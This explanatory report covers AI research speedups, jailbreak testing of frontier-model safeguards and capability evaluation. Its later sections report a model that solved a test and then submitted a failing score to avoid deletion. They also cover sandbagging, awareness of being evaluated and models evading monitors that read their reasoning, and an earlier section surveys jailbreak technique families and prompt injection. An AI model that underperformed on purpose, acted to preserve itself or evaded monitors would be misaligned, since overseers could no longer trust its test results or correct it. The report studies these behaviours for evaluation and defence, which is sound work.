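Even with these limits, outside access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In August the company said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2, though it thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version,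 and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) points out that, until this assessment, details about such risks had come mainly from the AI companies.

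### A jump or a faster pace

A single large improvement can look like a faster rate of progress for a while. Suppose a new model brings a one-time gain worth a year of ordinary progress, and then the old pace resumes. After one year, the company will have made two years' worth of progress, the same as if its pace had doubled. After two years, it will have made three years' worth, whereas a doubled pace would have produced four.

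Anthropic's public models alone could be explained by a jump at Mythos Preview. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out, because they continue to improve at the faster pace. The pseudonymous writer dprkay agrees that a jump alone cannot explain the data, but thinks a jump combined with a smaller change of pace could. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) refits METR's graph on that basis, with the following results.

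| Analysis | Progress compared with the earlier rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Steady acceleration, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times | METR |
| Steady acceleration, all developers' models | 1.4 times | METR |
| A jump at Mythos, then a faster pace | 1.63 times | dprkay |
| The same, with the faster pace starting ten weeks later | 1.69 times | dprkay |

These are informal refits of a graph with few points and wide error bars, and dprkay acknowledges that the pattern could be noise. They still show that the public data are not enough to tell how much of the improvement came from a faster pace. In dprkay's preferred reading, progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and only recently reached twice the old rate.

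Another explanation is that Anthropic was late to benefit from reinforcement learning for reasoning. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes that progress at OpenAI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, while Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Each company therefore had one doubling, and OpenAI's came before coding agents were good enough to explain it. Epoch AI also dates an acceleration in several measures to the reasoning models of 2024, but warns that it may not extend to tasks whose results are hard to verify.

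This explanation fits METR's finding that the speedup is smaller when measured across all developers, because the earlier period would already include OpenAI's faster progress. It also fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. METR disagrees with it about why the faster pace has lasted, but METR's evidence on that point is largely hidden. Hiring may also have helped; by dprkay's count, two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned it as one of the main factors.

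### How much faster researchers would have to work

If AI has doubled the overall rate of progress, it must have much more than doubled researchers' productivity. METR's Ajeya Cotra, who did not take part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better methods. If each used to contribute half and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If compute used to contribute only a third, methods must improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the speedup and AI's share of it.

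Finding better methods also takes computing, because researchers have to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple model in which labor and computing for experiments are equally important:

rate of improvement in methods = √(labor × computing for experiments)

If computing stays fixed, doubling the left side takes four times as much labor, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra therefore estimates, with wide uncertainty, that AI may now multiply Anthropic's research labor by about ten.

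Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12, but METR has criticized staff surveys, which is a reason not to treat this as strong confirmation. The result also depends on how important computing is assumed to be. If labor has an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, methods improve 2.5 times as fast with 3.7 times the labor instead of 6.25 times. If the speedup has another cause, such as the late arrival of reasoning training, the calculation overstates AI's contribution.

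The model also leaves open how much further AI could speed up research without more computing. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a doubling driven by extra labor rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing would prevent any large speedup. He still thinks a shortage could limit the speedup later, and that some better methods may emerge only when companies train larger models. METR foresaw no obvious bottleneck over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis.

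## Testing whether safeguards resist jailbreaks

By the end of 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had tested. A universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests in a domain, so someone can use it throughout a harmful project. AISI's experts once needed minutes to find one, but later needed hours on the best-protected models. The protection from this delay depends partly on what happens when the person who finds a jailbreak shares it.

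### The layers under attack

Developers protect a model in several layers because any single layer will miss some attacks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trained the model to refuse harmful requests. A fast classifier (a program that sorts content into categories) checks every conversation for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity topics. It passes anything it flags to a slower reasoning model that can block the reply. In higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors the model's internal activity and pauses the reply when harmful content seems likely to follow. OpenAI also tracks accounts and may restrict or ban those that repeatedly cross its limits. Vetted biologists and security researchers can apply for looser limits.

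A test result applies only to the safeguards the testers left on. OpenAI ran a fixed set of adversarial prompts against its models without the production classifiers. On the severe biology prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10.3% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 98.2%. The gap probably overstates the improvement, because automated attackers had designed the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. But half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so Astra had not simply learned to recognize the attacks it trained on.

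A model could also get a perfect score by refusing everything, so SecureBio tested Astra with its safeguards on, using both harmful and harmless biology requests. Astra refused 82.9% of the harmful requests, compared with 66.2% for Sol, but answered 95.3% of the harmless ones, compared with 99% for Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that also weighs answering harmful requests against refusing harmless ones. It combines four public tests with a new one that checks whether models still refuse harmful requests under common attacks.

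### Kinds of attack

How well safeguards resist jailbreaks depends heavily on what the attacker can see and change. The public sees only the model's replies, but hired testers often see more. OpenAI told the private companies that attacked Astra which layer had blocked each attempt. In earlier biological testing, it let AISI read the reasoning of its safety monitors and turn off some protections to examine others. Anyone with a model's weights can remove the safeguards altogether.

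Extra access helps testers find weaknesses that an outsider would probably need longer to find. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* still recommends giving testers such advantages, because a real attacker might put in much more effort. It also recommends keeping the testers separate from the people who build the safeguards, so that the two groups don't share blind spots.

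Attacks also vary in effort, from copying a prompt off the internet to days of expert work, and in how automated they are. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, distinguish static attacks, which the attacker fixes in advance, from dynamic attacks, which change in response to the model. Static attacks take few enough resources to run by the thousand. Dynamic attacks take more resources but can be especially effective against well-protected models. Attacks also differ in how broadly they work, from a trick that works on one question to a universal jailbreak that works in several domains.

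Most techniques belong to one of a few broad families:

- rewording, which includes translating or encoding a request
- role framing, which places the request in a fiction or gives the model a persona
- long conversations, which approach the harmful request over many turns
- automated search, in which a program tries and adjusts many inputs
- fine-tuning of open weights, which trains the refusals away

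Attackers often combine jailbreak techniques. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) examines 28 jailbreaks, of which 19 use ciphers and some stack several techniques. Most of the 28 came from people who had attacked real products, either through Anthropic's bounty program or for the British and American government institutes.

### Success rates and attempt budgets

The simplest metric is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that get harmful help. It means little without an attempt budget, the number of attempts an attacker can make. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

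1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each jailbreak attempt has a 2% chance of success, an attacker has about an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and about an 87% chance in 100. A developer could therefore accurately report that its model resists 98% of attacks even though most people who tried 100 times would get through. Even at a success rate of 0.1%, an attacker who can automate 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

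Timm and colleagues, most of them at the research organization FAR.AI, assembled 1,000 static attacks at random from a list of known techniques and tried them on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Eighteen, or 1.8%, were universal jailbreaks, close to the 2% in the example. At that rate, someone who tried 100 such combinations would have an 84% chance of finding at least one.

However, attempts are often not independent. Repeating a prompt that never works achieves nothing, while an attacker who learns from each failure will do better than the formula predicts. Testers can avoid guessing by measuring how often safeguards fail over different numbers of attempts. In its tests with long conversations, OpenAI counts the model as successful against n attacks only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

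The security company Gray Swan tested Astra against a related attack, indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads. When allowed 15 attempts per scenario, attackers succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Was the answer any use?

Testers also need a way to decide whether each attack succeeded. Early studies often counted any reply that did not begin with a standard refusal phrase as a success, even if it was evasive or useless. In 2024 two public benchmarks offered better methods. HarmBench uses a classifier trained to judge whether a reply is an instance of a specified harmful behavior. StrongREJECT gives refusals a score of zero and uses a language model to rate how specific and convincing other replies are. Scores range from 0 to 1, so a vague answer scores lower than a detailed one.

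*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six such graders with human judgments. On 400 replies, StrongREJECT agreed with people 89.5% of the time and HarmBench 88.3%. JADES, a newer method that splits each harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answers separately, agreed 92.3% of the time.

Graders were less accurate on replies that contained no outright refusal. On 330 of these, a grader called JailbreakBench agreed with people 85.5% of the time. Mu's figures imply that it counted 85 replies as successful attacks, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 real successes. Because these mistakes partly cancel out, the overall success rate comes to 26% instead of 22%, even though more than a third of the replies it counted as successes were not. Both sets of replies came from old models, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, and each set came from a team that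 had also designed one of the graders.

Grading errors matter most for the best-protected models. On the set of 400, even JADES wrongly counted 5.8% of failed attacks as successes. At that rate, attacks on a model that never gave harmful help would appear to succeed 5.8% of the time. Researchers can reduce the problem by requiring an attack to work on many requests. Timm and colleagues called a jailbreak universal only if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in a domain, a result that occasional false positives are unlikely to produce. But their grader missed 23.6% of real successes. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would appear to work on about 69% and would not count as universal.

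Timm and colleagues did not check whether the replies were accurate or would help anyone do harm, and specific, convincing answers can still be wrong. Earlier research found that a jailbreak can make a model less capable, a loss known as the jailbreak tax. But Timm and colleagues cite *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* as evidence that the loss disappears as models improve. A developer therefore can't assume that a jailbroken frontier model will be too impaired to help.

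### Expert hours and bounties

AISI often measures a safeguard's strength by timing how long AISI experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Attackers also have limited time, so this measure is more relevant to real attacks than a success rate is. But in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, Davies calls it "a pretty rough metric". The result depends on the testers' skill, the attacks they already know and how much of the system they can see.

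Luck also affects how long a search takes. If search times vary like waiting times for random events, a single seven-hour search is compatible with an average anywhere from about 2 hours to more than 270. Several teams working separately would give a better estimate, but expert time is expensive.

Bug bounties, in which a developer pays outsiders who report jailbreaks, bring in many more people. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a protocol in which Anthropic gives participants eight harmful requests and asks for a single method that works on all of them. A reply counts as a success if it scores at least half as high as an answer from a model without safeguards. Participants report how long they spent, which Anthropic can't easily check.

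The number of queries without a successful jailbreak can also be misleading, because some participants may use the access for ordinary work, and including their queries would make the safeguards look stronger than they are. Anthropic therefore counts queries only from participants whose requests the classifiers refuse more than 5% of the time. When nobody claims a bounty, the safeguards may be strong, but the reward may also have been too small, or someone may have found a jailbreak and not reported it.

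### AISI's findings up to 2025

AISI tested two leading systems, released six months apart, with biological misuse requests. An expert needed about 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack on the earlier system, while experts needed more than seven hours on the later one and had to invent a new attack. The two attacks worked about equally well. AISI describes the change as a roughly 40-fold increase in effort and expects that a novice would take far longer than seven hours.

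The comparison shows that safeguards can improve quickly, but it covers only two systems and one of the most heavily defended subjects. According to Davies, AISI needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Companies had concentrated on biology, partly because the most dangerous biological questions have few innocent uses, so they are easier to block without annoying ordinary users. The time needed to jailbreak recent models from different companies ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours.

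Open-weight models were much easier to attack than well-defended closed ones. AISI has seen early evidence that removing harmful material from the training data can keep a model from learning dangerous skills while preserving useful ones, but it is unclear how well this works in practice.

AISI found little sign that more capable models resist attacks better, although many people had expected them to be better at noticing when someone was trying to trick them. Models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how often attacks from a public competition succeeded against them (R² = 0.097). A more capable model can be easier to exploit, for instance if it understands an encoding that a weaker monitor can't read. AISI concluded that a safeguard's strength depends mostly on how much effort the company puts into it.

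### The 2026 models

The 2026 results look contradictory until the methods are compared.

| Model | Test | Universal jailbreaks found | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | AISI's experts, cyber requests | One, after six hours of work | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.5 | 1,500 static attacks | None | Timm and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 | AISI's experts, cyber requests, before release | At least one in every round, some within hours | Penligent |
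| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,500 static attacks | None | Timm and colleagues |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1,500 static attacks | None | Timm and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,500 static attacks | 249 | Timm and colleagues |
| Grok 4.5 | 1,500 static attacks | 448 | Timm and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra | Four private companies, before release | None that met OpenAI's criteria | OpenAI |

The 1,500 static attacks were the 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced attacker put together. On Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 77% of the expert's. Timm and colleagues estimate that finding such an attack by random search would cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, assuming the attacker already has the team's software.

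Even if none of 1,000 random attacks works, up to about 0.3% of the possible combinations could still work, at the usual 95% confidence level. Timm and colleagues' list of techniques allows more than 100 million combinations, so as many as 300,000 could work on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The study didn't test dynamic attacks. FAR.AI presents its test as a minimum standard and acknowledges that a model that passes may still be insecure.

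AISI's experts took six hours to find a jailbreak that defeated GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards on every malicious request OpenAI supplied, including long agent tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but The Decoder reports that a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. AISI still found new ones in every round of testing, according to the security vendor Penligent, which draws on OpenAI's system card. OpenAI fixed the jailbreaks AISI reported, which may help explain why the later static test of GPT-5.6 Sol found nothing.

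GPT-6 Astra has the strongest published result against adaptive attackers. Four companies tested it with more information than an ordinary user has, combining human expertise with automated tools. They found no jailbreak that unlocked behavior OpenAI meant to block while leaving the model's abilities largely intact. In its own searches, however, OpenAI found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and it added protections against them. OpenAI expects some universal jailbreaks to exist for any model of this kind, and aims to ensure that finding them takes a lot of time and resources.

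Progress was also uneven within a single company's models. Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks for biology when their expert attacked Grok 4.3. They found none when they ran the same attacks against Grok 4.5. In the other domains, Grok 4.5 was about as vulnerable as Grok 4.3 or more so.

### Turning effort into an estimate of risk

AISI recommends deciding what the safeguards must achieve before testing them. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps:

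1. State what the safeguards must prevent, and which attackers they must stop.
2. List the safeguards, including those that block harmful replies, those that keep attackers off the system, and those that keep the other two working over time.
3. Gather evidence that they work, with third parties either doing some of the testing or reviewing the results.
4. Plan regular retesting.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough, and give the reasons.

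These steps leave open how many hours of resistance are enough. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the safety case by Clymer and colleagues as one way to answer that question. To calculate the effect of the delay that safeguards cause, let r be the number of harmful requests a novice needs answered and Q the number they can make per day without safeguards. If getting past the safeguards for all r requests takes E(r) extra days, then

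p_after(r/Q + E(r)) = p_before(r/Q)

where p is the chance of success after a given amount of time, before or after the developer adds safeguards. The novice ends up with the same chance of success but reaches it later.

Suppose a novice needs 100 answers from the model, can get five a day, and has a 10% chance of causing the harm once they have them all. Getting the answers takes 20 days without safeguards, or 60 if evading the safeguards adds 40 days. If half of all novices would keep going for 20 days but only one in ten would keep going for 60, the safeguards cut the share of attempts that succeed from 5% to 1%. Multiplying that share by the number of attempts a year and the harm from each success gives the annual risk with the model released.

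A separate test measures how much time account bans add for an attacker, because testers who kept losing their accounts would have less time to look for jailbreaks. Another team tries to get around the identity checks to estimate how long a ban would delay an attacker. Experts then adjust the estimate for illegal methods that the team can't use.

The final estimate depends heavily on guesses about how many novices would try and how long each would persist. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. Google DeepMind also says that current methods can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous ability, but that more research is needed to relate that difficulty to overall risk. The calculation is still useful for comparing safeguards because it shows which assumptions matter most. In the example, novices' willingness to persist matters as much as the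 40 days of delay.

### When someone shares a jailbreak

If one expert spends seven hours finding a universal jailbreak and publishes it, everyone else only has to find the post. In the example above, the 40 days of delay could almost vanish, and the success rate would return to about 5%. On this view, it matters very little how hard it is for the average attacker to find a jailbreak alone.

But publishing a jailbreak also alerts the developer. Timm and colleagues expect exact copies of public jailbreaks to work less well because companies fix the ones that spread widely. They adapted the underlying techniques instead, which takes some skill. Someone who keeps a jailbreak private can use it for longer, but it helps far fewer people, and that person's account may also attract attention if the project requires hundreds of suspicious requests.

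Clymer and colleagues simulated the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards. With their example inputs, the risk took three months to pass the developer's limit because novices still needed a long time to finish their projects. A developer that could fix the problem or restrict access within one month would therefore act in time. For harms that develop this slowly, safeguards that take many hours to defeat provide protection, as long as the developer learns of new jailbreaks and responds quickly.

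The same argument is much weaker for cyberattacks. With its safeguards off, GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours to break into AISI's hardest simulated network. An attacker with a jailbreak that worked as well as removing the safeguards could do a great deal of damage within a month. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their approach probably can't handle harms this fast, and leave the problem open. Fixes may not last either. AISI expected more testing of GPT-5.6 to uncover attacks similar to those OpenAI had just fixed, and in February 2026 it described an automated way to produce universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

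Attackers can also switch to a model with weaker safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) argues that frontier AI is only as safe as its weakest model. This argument is most convincing when the two models are about equally capable. If the weakly protected model is less capable, attackers lose some ability by switching, and strong safeguards on the best models still delay the spread of their most dangerous skills. AISI calls this delay an adaptation buffer. In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity, so even perfect safeguards on closed models would keep a new ability from attackers for only about that long.

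## Whether a low score means low ability

A developer that argues its model is too weak to cause a harm relies on tests the model failed, but models sometimes fail tests they could pass. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that when the best models got 20 times as much compute on AISI's cyber tasks, the length of task they could finish 80% of the time rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. Poor prompts and missing tools can also lower a score. A model could also underperform on purpose, although most evidence for that comes from models that researchers trained to do it.

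### Drawing out a model's ability

Elicitation usually starts with the prompt. Testers might ask the model to plan before acting, or to break a problem into parts. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025, also lists stronger methods. Testers can give the model a command line or internet access, put it in a scaffold that prompts it to revise its work in stages, or run several copies that criticize one another's answers. AISI cites research in which such methods improved performance about as much as using 5 to 20 times more computing power in training would have.

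Testers can also let the model try many times and keep the best answer, but this works only if someone can recognize it. An attacker can easily see whether an exploit works, but a novice with ten virus protocols, one of them correct, may be no better off than with a single protocol.

Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, can teach a model the format and working habits a task requires. It can also remove refusals, and some developers supply a helpful-only version to avoid them. According to *White Box Control at UK AISI*, AISI searched the records of its past tests and found some "soft refusals", in which a model holds back without openly declining. A grader could easily mistake such an answer for poor work.

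How hard testers should try to draw out a model's abilities depends on the threat model. AISI points out that attackers differ in their skill with models, their knowledge of the subject and the computing they can afford. If engineers need a month to build a scaffold, a score obtained with it is better evidence of what a state could do with the model than of what a novice could do. But once someone publishes the scaffold, novices can use it too.

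### Development tasks and test tasks

An evaluator who tries many prompts and reports the best score will overestimate the model. Suppose 20 prompts are equally good, and the model has a 40% chance of solving any given task with each one. On a set of 50 tasks, the scores will differ by luck, and the highest of the 20 will average about 53%. Evaluators therefore choose their methods on one set of tasks, the development set, and measure the score on another. On the second set, the winning prompt's expected score is 40%.

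The two sets should not share tasks, but they should be similar in kind. A scaffold tuned only on web exploits may do badly at reverse engineering, which would make the score too low. AISI's protocol covers both problems. It also has researchers set a baseline, choose a type of analysis and run a small pilot study. They report which methods worked and which failed, so that colleagues don't repeat the failed ones. They look for gross failures, check that the model is using its tools properly, and try any prompting techniques that might still help.

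Some runs will still fail for reasons that have little to do with ability. Guidelines from METR (2024) distinguish "spurious" failures, such as those caused by faulty tools, from "real" ones. Evaluators can correct a spurious failure even during the final test, by fixing the problem and rerunning the task or by counting the run as a success. They should try to overcome real failures on the development set, but must not correct any that remain in the final test, because that would be doing part of the test for the model.

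It takes judgment to tell whether a low score reflects a model's limits or the way it was tested. If an agent keeps losing track of its files, an evaluator might call that a real weakness, but an attacker might fix it with a few lines of code. In July 2026, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government testing bodies, included elicitation experiments in its best practices for third-party evaluators. Shared methods make low scores easier to compare, but someone may still find a better method after a model's release.

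### AISI's study of computing budgets

Every test of an agent has to stop at some point, and evaluators often set the limit in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Until recently the limit made little difference, because models soon lost track of their work or failed to recover from a mistake. AISI found that this began to change with models released in November 2025.

For *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five public benchmarks. These models came out between May 2025 and March 2026, and all used the same simple scaffold. AISI also reused earlier results from two cyber tests (a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks and The Last Ones), bringing the total to 12 models.

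AISI gave the models large token budgets and had them summarize their earlier work when the record grew too long. A model could submit up to 999 answers in a run, but the run ended if it kept repeating itself. Each model attempted each task in ten runs. In five of them, the system told the model whether each answer was right, and in the other five it confirmed only that the answer had been saved.

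| Benchmark | Usual limit, in tokens | AISI's limit, in tokens | Average gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
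| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because their usual token limits were already high. Performance on them rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. The FrontierMath figure is less certain because it comes from only 12 problems.

On HealthBench, longer runs barely helped, but when AISI divided the same total budget among ten separate runs and counted the best one, the success rate rose from 50% to 78%. The same method raised the rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath. Starting over takes little compute on a short question, while a long problem may need most of the budget for a single attempt. So if one way of using more compute doesn't raise a score, another way still might.

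These gains depend on someone being able to pick out the right answer. AISI counted a run as a success if any submission was correct, even when the model had no way to identify it. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the success rate on most of the benchmarks. Accepting any correct submission makes sense for hacking, where attackers can see whether they got in, but would overstate a novice's chances with a virus protocol.

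### Why newer models gain more

AISI compared generations of models on the five benchmarks and the capture-the-flag tasks. Newer models solved more tasks on all six test sets, were more consistent on five, and used fewer tokens on four. They gained more from large budgets mainly because they could solve harder tasks and solve them more reliably.

A large token budget is more useful to a more reliable model. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of making an unrecoverable mistake in every million tokens. It will still be on track 35% of the time after 10 million tokens, but only 0.5% of the time after 50 million, so most of the extra budget is wasted. For a model with a 2% chance of such a mistake, those figures are 82% and 36%. Stopping both models at 10 million tokens would hide much of the more reliable model's advantage.

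Progress was uneven, however. On roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite, newer models did worse than their predecessors.

AISI and the security company Irregular had already found in March 2026 that larger budgets led to large gains on cyber tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

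In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that goes from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, or about 5.4 points per doubling. Gaining another 5.4 points would take a budget of 100 million tokens. AISI and Irregular had too few runs to estimate the success rates precisely, and they couldn't separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's.

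### Capability curves and the choice of a budget

AISI recommends replacing the single score with a capability curve, which plots success against the computing budget. If the curve is still rising where the test stops, the final score is a lower bound on the model's ability. On the capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

A model's score can level off for different reasons as it uses more tokens. On The Last Ones, the scores of both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview leveled off within the 100-million-token limit. AISI thinks Sonnet 4.5 had reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

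A fixed budget can also make progress look slower, because it cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI found that doubling the time a task takes a person multiplies the tokens an agent needs by about 1.6 to 2. No model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI's earlier estimate that cyber time horizons double every 4.7 months came from tests limited to 2.5 million tokens. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens. If the same correction applied to the 4.7-month figure, the doubling time would be about 2.9 months.

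The 14-hour horizon at the larger budget is rough because the longest narrow task in AISI's suite would take an expert about 12 hours. Still, the increase from 2 hours is too large to dismiss as a problem with the longest tasks.

In a review of ways to measure agents' ability, METR concludes that a single score is enough when performance levels off at a fairly small budget. When performance keeps improving, evaluators need a measure that takes the budget into account. Ideally they would also tell the agent its budget, because a day's work calls for a different strategy from a week's. METR doesn't know how much difference this makes in practice.

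An evaluator can base the budget on what the attacker in the threat model could afford. AISI's runs with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. The novices in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues had less than $30,000, enough for nearly 3,000 average runs. A single run of 2.5 million tokens would therefore understate what even those attackers could do. AI companies can spend far more on automating research. On MirrorCode, which tests whether models can rebuild existing programs from scratch, one recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress on work that would take an engineer weeks.

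Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If a $2 run succeeds 2% of the time, a $10 run 20%, and a $60 run 40%, the costs per success are $100, $50 and $150. AISI and Irregular suggest finding the budget with the lowest cost per success, which in this case is $10 per run.

That budget suits an attacker who can try many targets. An attacker who has one chance at a particular target might pay $60 to double the odds, so an evaluator concerned about that attacker should keep raising the limit until the success rate stops rising. AISI is developing a "minimum informative budget" by checking when more computing stops helping a model solve new tasks. As prices fall, attackers will also be able to afford more computing later in a model's life.

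### Sandbagging

A larger budget won't reveal an ability that a model is deliberately hiding. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, though nobody had told it to preserve itself.

AISI studied how to catch sandbagging by holding an auditing game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). A red team of three or four people fine-tuned five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions. A blue team of the same size had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tests, without knowing how the red team had trained them.

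To win outright, the blue team had to assign a sandbagging probability of at least 90% to every model that was sandbagging and no more than 50% to every model that wasn't. A referee also had to rate the evidence for each accusation at least 4 out of 7 for clarity.

AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* reports that the blue team, which had ten detection methods, could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from the others. Methods that examined only the models' answers failed because the red team had trained the sandbagging models to imitate a weaker model, and a good enough imitation makes mistakes that look like those of a model that is actually weaker.

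Linear probes, which look for telltale patterns in a model's internal activity, were more promising, but other behaviors that the red team had trained into the models could make the probes give wrong results. In separate work, AISI got encouraging early results with probes but found that they performed worse on some other models.

Changing the prompts was also unreliable. Further training worked best. After training on a single correct demonstration of a task, the sandbagging models consistently performed at their full ability.

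Training on one demonstration can't teach a model much biology or programming. If the score rises sharply, most of the ability was probably there already, and the training changed whether the model used it. However, the same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, perhaps by showing them what kind of answer the test required, so a higher score doesn't prove deception. The cause hardly matters for a capability evaluation, because the evaluator wants to know the model's full ability. Deliberate underperformance would still be a serious finding about the model's propensities and a reason to distrust its other results.

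Further training may work less well outside the game, because evaluators can't demonstrate the right answer to a research problem that nobody has solved. The researchers acknowledge in a post about the study, *auditing games for sandbagging paper*, that they used only benchmarks with clear correct answers and that open-ended tasks might be harder to audit. Both sandbagging models came from the same Llama model, and the game was too small to estimate how often each method would succeed.

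A model that learned to sandbag on its own might also be harder to retrain than one that researchers fine-tuned to do it. Reinforcement learning, for example, works by rewarding good attempts, so it fails if the model never makes one. Outside evaluators also need the developer's permission to train a closed model. The researchers recommend that developers train models on examples like those in the test to remove any sandbagging, even if they don't suspect any.

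AISI also searched data from its past tests, covering many models and tasks, and found no evidence of sandbagging. This is somewhat reassuring, but AISI looked for overt signs, so it would probably have missed a model that imitated a weaker one well.

### Measuring evaluation awareness

Researchers can look for evaluation awareness in a model's written reasoning, test how well it distinguishes evaluations from real use, or examine its internal activity. The results differ greatly because the methods measure different things.

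AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Anthropic's figure for the same model is 43%. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic had an investigator review each transcript from an automated audit, using tools for reading the model's internal activity. A judge then scored the evidence from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more meant that awareness of the test was connected to a specific choice the model made.

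| Model | What the researchers counted | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Correctly identified evaluations | 80% | IAPS |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Disclosed that it thought it was in a test | 2.3% | IAPS |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Internal signs that awareness influenced a choice | 35% | cheema |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Internal signs that awareness influenced a choice | 36% | cheema |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Internal signs that awareness influenced a choice | 43% | cheema |
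| Claude Mythos 5.2, pre-release | Considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation | 96% | AISI |

A model can consider that it might be in a test and then act as it would have anyway, so the 96% figure does not mean that Mythos 5.2 changed its behavior in 96% of cases. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes, also reports more signs that the model detected it was in a test. In some tests, the model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

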